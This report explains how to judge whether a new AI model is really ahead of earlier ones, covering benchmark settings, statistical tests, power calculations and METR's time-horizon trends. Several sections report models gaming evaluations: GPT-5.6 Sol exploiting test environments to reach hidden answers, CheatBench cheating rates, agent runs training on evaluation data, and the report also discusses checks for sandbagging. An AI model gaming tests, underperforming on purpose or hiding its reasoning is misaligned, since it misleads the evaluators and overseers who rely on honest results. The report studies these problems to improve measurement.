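An old model's score can also change when its developer runs it at a different setting. OpenAI edited scores in its Astra announcement after publication, according to a Fortune analysis described by The Next Web. OpenAI raised Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%, and said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that isn't commercially available in Sol. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These edits changed Astra's apparent lead on both tests within a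 few hours.

### Anthropic's experiment with hardware

Agents install software and run programs and tests as they work, so their success can depend on the memory and processors available. Anthropic discovered how much this matters when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of the benchmark's tasks were failing because of technical errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

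Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the difference to how the two systems enforced the benchmark's recommended resources. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it used more than the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

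| Resource limit | Failures from technical errors | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | no clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline (p < 0.01) |

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount prevented most of the crashes, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced technical errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. The extra memory let the agent use methods that would otherwise have been impossible, such as installing large packages or running heavy tests.

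One task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need little memory. The memory limit can therefore affect which model scores higher, even when both run on identical machines.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when many customers were using it, but did not measure this.

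Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. Sampling error accounts for 1 to 2 points, and moderate differences in resources can add almost 2 more. Sol's 2.8-point lead over Fable 5 on an index of coding agents is small enough that the settings need checking. The 6-point spread is between the two most extreme settings, so two careful evaluators would usually differ by less. Anthropic replicated the finding on several of its own models but had not rigorously tested other companies' models.

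For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed Anthropic's method by running the tasks with plenty of resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the results, including an 8-hour limit for each task. Evaluators also need a rule for the crashes that remain. Sun and Hansen rerun attempts that fail for technical reasons, while an evaluator who records them as failures will give the same model a lower score.

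### Three ways to score cheating

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. Automatic scoring records a cheating attempt as a success, but the attempt does not show whether the model can do the task. An evaluator can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or discard it.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It cheats on 30 and, of the other 70, passes 40 and fails 30. The last column uses METR's formula with a slope of 1, so the horizon equals the task length multiplied by the odds of success.

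| Treatment of the 30 cheating attempts | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 10.7 hours |
| Discard | 57% (40 of 70) | 21.3 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 37.3 hours |

Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, while counting it as success overstates its ability if it cheated because it was stuck. If the evaluators have found every case, the model's honest success rate is between 40% and 70%.

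Discarding the attempts gives an accurate score only if the model would have succeeded on 57% of the tasks where it cheated, the same rate as on the others. If it cheats mainly on tasks it finds difficult, its true rate on those tasks is lower, and discarding the attempts makes its score too high. Discarding can also remove all the data for some tasks. Undetected cheating raises the score under all three rules.

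The choice of rule affects some models much more than others. CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. The rates may be quite different on an ordinary task suite, but with a gap this wide, applying the same scoring rule to every model could change their ranking.

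### How cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol unmeasurable

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of 228 tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in ReAct. In some cases Sol exploited the test environment to get information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR calculated three horizons from the same attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
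|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would be more than twenty times that of Opus 4.6. Depending on the scoring rule alone, Sol could therefore look ordinary or like the largest advance METR had ever measured.

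METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The 11.3-hour figure follows METR's usual method, but with so many cases of cheating, it depends heavily on finding them and on treating every one as a failure. The figure of over 270 hours credits Sol for tasks it did not properly complete, and is far above the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its suite unreliable. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

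METR also believes the harness's instructions and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Different instructions might have produced a different horizon for the same model.

If METR's reviewers caught nearly all the cheating, the results still support a lower limit of about 5 hours. But they give no usable upper limit, so METR had to base its conclusion on other evidence.

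The choice mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An AI monitor checked 385 attempts for cheating and flagged 27, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14 of them, about 4% of all attempts. The published horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes counts those 14 as failures. Counting them as successes raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR then also removed the seven faulty tasks it had found, which favoured the model further and raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR still considered that far from concerning.

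The monitor had previously caught 95% of known cheating by other models. This is good evidence that it detects familiar methods, but a new model may cheat in ways the monitor's developers have not seen. Nearly half of the monitor's 27 alarms were false, so people had to review them to avoid penalising honest work.

Even this modest effect could distort a comparison if evaluators applied different rules to the two models. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's published horizon is 18% longer, but it would have been 68% longer if METR had counted the new model's cheating as success and left GPT-5's figure unchanged.

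Evaluators can report the results under all three rules, as METR did for Sol, and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, a better remedy is to close the loopholes, clarify the instructions and rerun the affected tasks. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. After changing the tasks or instructions, evaluators must rerun the earlier models too.

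### Models that hold back or refuse

Sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs badly on a test, would make a large advance look small. METR used an AI monitor and human reviewers to look for it in 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's work and reasoning. The monitor flagged seven, and the reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR found no evidence that the model was sandbagging, but described its evidence against sandbagging as weak because a model might sandbag without mentioning it in its reasoning.

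Refusals cause a similar problem without any deception. A model may decline a cybersecurity task because its developer has restricted such work, and the refusal counts as a failure. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so the safeguards could have made Sol look weaker than a less restricted predecessor. OpenAI gave METR access to a "railfree" version of Sol as well as the final one, presumably to avoid this. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals, and report that refusals still cause many of the remaining errors.

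An outside evaluator cannot fully check for hidden abilities, so METR asked OpenAI for assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The ones that matter most for comparing it with earlier models were that:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the capabilities METR measured were consistent with the trend expected from the increase in training computation;
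- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results;
- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

If the assurance about suppressed capabilities was false, the scores may have been too low. If the assurance about techniques was false, METR may have tested the model in a much weaker form than OpenAI's staff could use. METR took all of these statements on trust. They are still useful, because OpenAI knows how it trained the model, and because a specific written statement makes it easier to hold the company accountable. But OpenAI had an interest in a favourable assessment, so they deserve less weight than a test METR could run itself.

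### What a report must disclose

A model's name may not identify the version evaluators tested. On 12 November 2025, when METR had been testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for more than a week, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was using and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR's main results come from after that notice. Old models can change too. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's scores for earlier models come from recent versions and may differ from the scores it first published. Testing the old and new models together is good practice, but the new model's measured lead may then differ from its lead over the old model as originally released.

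Vats and Golev recommend that every comparison include token use, response times and a full specification of the harness. Anthropic wants benchmarks to specify both the resources that each task is guaranteed and the point at which the system stops it. For others to check a claim that one model is far ahead of another, the report should give, for each model:

- the exact version, the reasoning effort and any safeguards that were active;
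- the harness with its version, instructions and tools, and how the evaluators chose it;
- the limits on tokens and time, and whether the score was still rising when the model reached them;
- the memory and processors available, and the rule for scoring technical failures;
- the number of refusals;
- the definition of cheating, the method of detecting it, the number of confirmed cases and the score under each of the three rules;
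- whether the evaluators ran the model themselves or copied an earlier score;
- any assurances from the developer that the evaluators could not verify.

Published evaluations often fall short of this. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by The Next Web, found that Astra's system card did not give the number of test items in OpenAI's internal test of false statements. In its post on Sol, METR is much more open about the main weakness of its evaluation, giving the horizon under all three rules. But METR does not say how many cheating attempts there were or which tasks they affected, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours depends on a few long tasks.

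## Telling a real difference from noise

Even when evaluators run two models under identical rules, the higher score may be due to luck. An agent that attempts the same task twice may pass once and fail once. The tasks in a suite are a sample of the software and research work that evaluators care about, and the other model might have scored higher on a different sample.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that keeps these two sources of chance apart. Suppose a model has some true chance of passing each task, such as 90% on one and 30% on another, and makes K attempts at each of n tasks. Then

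> variance of the average score = (V + R/K) / n

V is the variance of the true chances of success across tasks, and R is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. Increasing K, the number of runs per task, reduces only R/K, the noise between runs, while adding tasks reduces the contributions of both V and R/K.

If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, V is 1/12 and R is 1/6. A second run per task then cuts the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half, but unlimited runs would cut it by only two-thirds. METR's usual six to eight attempts per task already achieve most of that reduction.

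Whether the choice of tasks counts as noise depends on the claim. An evaluator needs only enough runs to show that a new model beats an old one on 500 particular tasks, but also needs enough tasks to show that it is better at software engineering.

### How much agents vary between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, or how far a typical run is from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

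At that median, the difference between single runs of two equally good agents has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 2-point lead based on one run each is about the size of gap that chance ordinarily produces.

The variation starts with tiny differences. In two attempts at a task from the Django project, one model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then worded its plan to look through the code differently. One attempt then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Both attempts were at temperature zero, which in theory should make a model's output identical each time but in practice does not, partly because of rounding in the computations.

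Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A model might then always pass a task it used to pass 60% of the time, and always fail one it used to pass 40% of the time. This reduces the noise between runs, but in his example it raises V, the variance in pass rates across tasks, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce V.

The models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged between 16% and 64%, and stronger models' scores may vary less between runs. For a model that scores 80% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed about 1.8 points, and it reaches that level only if the model has an 80% chance of solving each task.

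Results on research tasks can be noisier because a suite may contain only a few of them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied one machine-learning task, in which an agent has up to 40 experiments to improve a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score is the chance that the final program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Each of the six combinations of three harnesses and two models ran 52 times. The six average scores spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of a single combination, 0.0107. In comparisons of two harnesses with the same model and three runs each, the worse harness scored higher 28 to 44% of the time.

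Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then replaced one of the models with a larger one from the same family. The average score rose by 0.0091, about seven times its standard error (the typical chance error of an estimate), so the improvement was almost certainly real. But if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time. This result comes from a single task, but it adds to the doubt about small gaps between METR's expenditure horizons.

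### Unpaired and paired differences

An estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. Evaluators therefore usually call a difference statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 of its own standard errors. With one run on each of n pass/fail tasks, Miller's formulas are

> standard error of a score p = √(p(1 − p)/n)
>
> standard error of an unpaired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)
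>
> standard error of a paired difference = √(Var(d)/n)

In the last formula, d is the difference between the two models on a single task. It is +1 if only the new model passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they get the same result.

Suppose an old model scores 80% on 500 tasks and a new one scores 83%. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.79 and 1.68 points, so the standard error of the unpaired difference is 2.45 points. The 3-point lead is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

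The evaluator can learn more by comparing the models task by task. Suppose the results look like this:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 390 | 10 |
| Old model fails | 25 | 75 |

The new model solves 25 tasks that the other model fails, and fails 10 that the other model solves. They therefore disagree on 35 tasks, or 7%, so Var(d) is 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691, and the standard error of the paired difference is 1.18 points. The same 3-point lead is now about 2.55 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 5.3 points.

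The unpaired calculation allows for the chance that one model got easier tasks, which cannot happen when both attempt the same ones. Pairing reduces noise whenever the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra runs, but it does require the results for each task, which many announcements leave out.

### The exact McNemar test

When the two models' results differ on only a few tasks, the 1.96 rule becomes unreliable, and an exact McNemar test is safer. The test uses only those tasks. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the evaluator calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For 25 gains and 10 losses, this is 1.7% of the time (p = 0.017).

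*MINDFORGE* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2027) used the test to check whether extra training had improved a small coding model. On one benchmark, the trained model gained 18 tasks and lost 2, which gives p = 0.0004. A common approximation to the test can mislead when there are few gains and losses. For 9 gains and 2 losses, it gives p = 0.035, while the exact value is 0.065. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents' failures, uses the exact test because the exact and approximate p-values fell on opposite sides of 0.05 in its data.

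For its lead to be significant at the 5% level, a new model must solve at least six tasks that the other model fails, and fail none that the other solves if it has only six. Five is too few because five flips of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that the smallest lead a suite of n tasks can confirm is therefore 6/n, or 12.5 points for 48 tasks. In practice the new model also fails some tasks that the other solves, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* estimates that a real lead would have to be 20.7 points for a 48-task suite to detect it 80% of the time. On a suite of seven tasks, the size of RE-Bench, the new model would have to solve six that the other fails and fail none that the other solves.

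Even 500 tasks may be too few to separate the leaders. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries in the top thirty. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks. The typical pair disagreed on 61 tasks, and with that many, the 3-point lead in the example would have given p of about 0.07.

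The test can find differences when they are large enough. On a version of the benchmark with 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of agents, it found significant differences between 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. On SWE-bench Verified, it found them between 194 of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, but not between any neighbours. A series of models can therefore improve a great deal without any model being significantly better than the one just before it.

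### Related tasks

All these formulas treat each task as separate evidence. In the example, suppose the 500 tasks are 100 families of five near-identical tasks, and a model always passes or fails a whole family. The new model's 25 gains then come from only five families, and its 10 losses from two. The exact McNemar test on families gives p = 0.45 instead of 0.017.

Most families are less uniform than this, so Miller uses a clustered standard error, which adjusts for how similar the results within each family actually are. For a paired difference, the evaluator takes each task's d, subtracts the average d, and adds up the results within each family. Then

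> clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared family totals) / n

If every task is its own family, the clustered standard error is almost the same as the ordinary one. In the example with 100 families, it rises from 1.18 to 2.63 points, so the lead is only 1.1 standard errors. On a real reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

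Results from repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated, so eight runs on each of 100 tasks don't give 800 independent results. Chen and colleagues accounted for this by averaging each task's runs before comparing the models.

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. If a new model does especially well on one project's tasks, much of its gain may come from that project. Standard errors clustered by project would account for this, but they would be unreliable with so few projects.

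### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

Two models can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though people often take overlap to mean that the models are equally good. In the 500-task example, the intervals are 76.5 to 83.5% for the old model and 79.7 to 86.3% for the new one. They overlap by almost 4 points, yet the paired difference is significant.

The same mistake is easy to make with time horizons. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon, from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, includes GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. But METR noted that the uncertainty in different measurements is "highly correlated", because much of it comes from the choice of tasks, which the models share.

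Suppose METR's bootstrap produces a hard, an average and an easy sample of tasks. The old model's horizon is 2, 4 and 8 hours on these samples, and the new model's is 3, 6 and 12 hours. The two ranges overlap from 3 to 8 hours, but the new model's horizon is 1.5 times as long on every sample. An evaluator should therefore use the same tasks for both models in each sample, calculate the ratio of their horizons, and report an interval for that ratio.

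The width of that interval depends on how strongly the errors correlate. METR puts the uncertainty from the choice of tasks at often a factor of 2 in each direction. On a logarithmic scale, the formula for a paired difference then gives the following results for two models whose intervals are both that wide:

| Correlation between the errors | Smallest significant ratio of horizons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 |
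| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 1.18 times GPT-5's, which would not be significant at any of these correlations. For larger steps, METR's own descriptions imply different correlations. According to the post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR's intervals are too wide to distinguish models whose abilities obviously differ. A reply from METR's side said that the differences are generally significant, which suggests a high correlation. But METR's January 2026 note says only that the errors for comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those for single models, which would put the correlation not far above 0.5. An advance of 1.6 or 1.8 times would be significant at the higher correlation but not at the lower one, so a claim about such an advance needs the interval for the ratio itself.

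### Small suites

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators should not use the rule with fewer than a few hundred tasks. If a model passes all 10 tasks in a suite, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model never fails. If it passes 18 of 20, the 95% interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%.

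Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests of models whose true scores they knew. With 100 tasks, 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower for smaller suites. Bootstrap intervals also failed on small suites.

For a single score, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

> (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

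with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 18 passes in 20, it runs from 70 to 97%, and for 10 in 10 from 72 to 100%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every true score from 0 to 100% as equally likely, updates this with the results, and gives almost the same lower limit for 10 in 10. For related tasks and other complicated cases, Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods, because on small suites even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow.

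Miller recommends the central limit theorem and considers bootstrapping unnecessary in simple cases. He and Bowyer and colleagues mostly have suites of different sizes in mind. Their methods give nearly the same answer on 500 tasks, and the error is modest even on 100, so Bowyer and colleagues' criticism matters most for research suites with a few dozen tasks. It may also apply to METR's horizon intervals for the strongest models, which come from a bootstrap that depends heavily on a few dozen long tasks. But Bowyer and colleagues tested average scores, so it is uncertain how far their result applies to horizons.

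### How many tasks and runs reveal a three-point gain

Before testing, an evaluator can calculate how likely a suite is to detect an advance of a given size. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test finds a real advance of that size four times out of five. For a 5% significance level, Miller's formula is

> tasks needed = 7.85 × (W + R_A/K + R_B/K) / δ²

Here δ is the advance to detect, K is the number of runs per task for each model, and R_A and R_B are the two models' run-to-run noise. W is the variance across tasks of the difference between the models' true chances of passing. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

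Miller's own example arrives at 969 tasks for a 3-point gain, without any noise between runs. It contains a slip, however. He takes W to be 1/9 for two models whose chances have a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives 1/12 for that correlation, and so about 730 tasks. The table uses the corrected value, and adds two cases based on how often the models disagree in a single run:

| Assumption | Runs per task | Tasks needed for a 3-point gain |
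|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread difficulty, correlation 0.5 | 1 | about 3,630 |
| The same | 4 | about 1,450 |
| The same | 8 | about 1,090 |
| The same | unlimited | about 730 |
| Models disagree on 12% of tasks, as is typical of neighbours on SWE-bench Verified | 1 | about 1,060 |
| Models disagree on 7% of tasks, as in the example above | 1 | about 600 |

Assuming that task difficulty is evenly spread is pessimistic for leading models. It implies that they disagree on about 42% of tasks in a single run, but top models with similar scores actually disagree on far fewer. Even so, all the cases need more than 500 tasks. If two models disagree on 12% of tasks and each is run once, SWE-bench Verified can reliably detect a lead of about 4.4 points.

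Bjarnason and colleagues reach a much more encouraging answer, because they count only the noise between runs. Their formula is

> runs needed per model = 2 × 7.85 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between complete runs of the suite. At their median of 1.5 points, a 3-point gain needs four runs of each model, a 2-point gain nine and a 1-point gain 36. Four runs can show that a new model is better on those 500 tasks. They cannot show that it would also be better on another 500.

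For the flight-delay task, the same formula gives about 21 runs per model to detect the improvement from the larger model, and 39 to 113 to tell the harnesses apart.

### How picking the best result inflates a record

If a developer runs a model ten times and publishes the best score, that score tends to be higher than the model's true average because of luck. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of five runs is on average 1.7 points too high, and the best of ten is 2.3 points too high. Publishing the best of several checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) has the same effect if the developer picks it using the same tasks that produce the published score.

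Agents can also get several attempts at each task. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If a developer compared a new model's 52.9% with an old model's 34.4%, it could claim an advance of 18.5 points even if the new model were no better.

Best-of-ten scores can also make real differences look smaller. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, illustrates this with invented figures for two models that average 33% and 53% but have best-of-ten scores of 93% and 96%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 3.

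A similar problem arises when developers test on many benchmarks and emphasise the ones where their model leads. If an evaluator compares a new model with an equally good one on 20 independent benchmarks, the new model has a 40% chance of a "significant" lead on at least one. The Holm correction guards against this by making the threshold stricter. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. When Liu and colleagues applied it to the 435 pairs of models in the top thirty, the number of significant differences fell from 194 to 41. The correction works only if the evaluator counts every comparison, including unpublished ones.

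The existing record has usually gone through the same selection. If many similar models have competed on a benchmark, the top one was probably lucky as well as good, so a new model's lead over that published score may understate its real advantage. Rerunning the old record holder removes that luck from the comparison.

Picking the highest score favours runs that cheated as well as runs that got lucky. On the flight-delay task, ten of the six combinations' 312 runs broke the data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding the ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the spread between the combinations' averages.

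Picking the best of several attempts is still a sensible way to use an agent if the user can tell which attempt is best. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected rule-breaking programs, chose the best of three on one set of flights and scored it on another. The typical result was 0.008 better than a single attempt. An evaluator can compare two models fairly in this way by giving both the same number of attempts and scoring the chosen ones on new data. The simplest way to check whether a record came from one lucky run is to run the model again.

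### When a test finds no significant advance

A non-significant result on a small suite does not show that the new model is no better. Suppose an old model passes 25 of 50 tasks and a new one passes 30, with nine gains and four losses. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.27, so the lead is not significant, but the approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +24 points. These results are compatible with no advance and with a very large one. An evaluator who reports only "no significant improvement" may lead readers to think a large advance is unlikely.

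To show that no large advance occurred, the evaluator has to first decide what would count as large, say 10 points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval is below that threshold. The 50-task result fails this check because its interval reaches 24 points. The 500-task result passes because its interval ends at 5.3 points. The same data can show both that the new model is better and that the advance is not large.

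Ruling out a large advance can take fewer tasks than confirming a small one. If two models are equally good and disagree on 12% of tasks, about 100 tasks with one run each give an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point advance. If the new model is actually 3 points better, the evaluator needs about 200 tasks for the same chance, because the true difference is closer to the 10 points being ruled out.

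An evaluator who claims that no large advance occurred should show that:

- they fixed the size of a "large" advance before seeing the results, and had a reason for it;
- the upper end of the interval for the difference, or for the ratio of time horizons, is below that size, after allowing for related tasks;
- the suite can detect such an advance, for example because it clearly separated two earlier models that far apart;
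- the upper limit stays below that size under other reasonable choices, such as a different rule for scoring cheating.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's switch to a larger model is a good example of the third check. Their test showed little difference between harnesses, but the larger model scored seven standard errors higher than the smaller one, so the test could detect a difference.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came fairly close to this standard. The upper end of the interval for the model's time horizon was 5 hours 50 minutes, about two and a half times GPT-5's estimated horizon, and METR had checked that the task suite could measure longer horizons. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol could not rule out a large advance because its interval had no usable upper limit.

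## Comparing a model with the trend

When capabilities improve quickly, most leading models set a record on some test, so a record is weak evidence of an unusual advance. Evaluators therefore often ask whether a new model is ahead of the trend, meaning that it scores higher than the past rate of progress predicts for its release date. If the lead is larger than the uncertainty can explain, the model is a trend break.

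For time horizons the prediction is simple. If the horizon doubles every D days, two models released d days apart should differ by

> expected ratio = 2^(d/D)

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and discussed a faster trend of about four months among the more recent models. The two rates lead to quite different expectations:

| Days between releases | Expected ratio, doubling every 4 months | Expected ratio, doubling every 7 months |
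|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| 60 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| 104 | 1.81 | 1.40 |
| 180 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 365 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came out sixty days after Opus 5, so a 40% longer horizon would only have matched the four-month trend. A model with five times the horizon of the previous year's leader would be well ahead of the seven-month trend but well behind the four-month one.

Evaluators can also express a lead in time, as D × log₂(measured horizon / predicted horizon), where D is the trend's doubling time. A model with twice the predicted horizon is four months ahead of the faster trend, or seven months ahead of the slower one.

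A single model's result is rarely enough to establish a break from the trend. Suppose the prediction is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in each direction and the new measurement by a factor of 2, which is roughly METR's precision. If the two errors are independent, the measured horizon must be about 2.2 times the prediction for the gap to be statistically significant. That is a lead of more than four and a half months on the faster trend and eight months on the slower one. The prediction and the measurement use the same tasks, so some of their errors cancel and the real threshold is somewhat lower.

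### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between two trends

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 104 days after GPT-5. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for it, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon would have given 3 hours 12 minutes, and doubling every four months would have given 4 hours 7 minutes, so the new model fell short of both. At the pace between these two models, the horizon would double about every 14 months. Yet METR reported that the result was between the predictions of its seven-month and four-month trends.

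Both statements can be true because METR fits each trend line to many models, and any one of them, including GPT-5, can be above or below it. If the new model was above the seven-month line in November, that line must have been below about 1 hour 55 minutes in August. GPT-5 was therefore at least 19% above the line, or more than seven weeks ahead of it. The table illustrates this with hypothetical values for the two lines.

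| | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 100 minutes | 120 minutes | 137 minutes |
| November 2025 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | 140 minutes | 217 minutes | 162 minutes |

In this example, GPT-5 is ahead of both trends. Its successor improves on it only slightly and falls between the two trends. This pattern is common because record results are often partly due to luck. When they are, comparing a new model only with the last record makes progress look too slow.

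METR's measurements were not precise enough to tell the two rates apart. If the errors for the two models had a correlation of 0.8, the true ratio between their horizons could be anywhere from about 0.76 to 1.83. That range includes 1 (no progress), the 1.40 expected at the slower rate and the 1.81 expected at the faster one. METR noted that the result was within the 95% confidence interval of both trends. "On-trend" therefore meant that METR saw no sign of a break, but it did not specify which trend OpenAI was following.

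METR had some other evidence that the improvement over GPT-5 was small. It gave the model two very long software projects: the text-based adventure game mentioned earlier and a program that tells users when and where to stargaze. The new model and an early version of it failed all five of their attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, though one attempt at the stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5's. Two projects that both models always fail are weak evidence of how much the models differ, but OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks also suggested a mild improvement.

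### Projecting the trend six months ahead

METR also wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI might build in the following six months if the trend held. It calculated one as follows:

1. It resampled its task results many times with a bootstrap. Each sample gave one plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years and one plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. In each sample, it moved the model's horizon 60 days into the past, in case OpenAI had already been using a similarly capable model internally before the release.
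3. It extended the horizon forward from that earlier date at the sample's growth rate.
4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded.

METR's limit for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the new model's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. This was cautious compared with a simpler projection. April was about five months away, and the 60-day allowance adds two more. Over those seven months, the horizon would grow to about 5 hours 24 minutes if it doubled every seven months, or about 9 hours if it doubled every four. METR's limit is higher because it also covers the chance that the starting horizon was too low or that OpenAI's growth was faster.

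METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give results below 20 hours, which it still considered too low to pose either of the dangers it was assessing. It had chosen the 60 days before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. It later received confidential information, which outsiders cannot check, that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit.

The percentile covers uncertainty about the past rate but not the chance that the rate changes. METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. The limit therefore applied only if the trend did not break, and could not be used as evidence that it would not.

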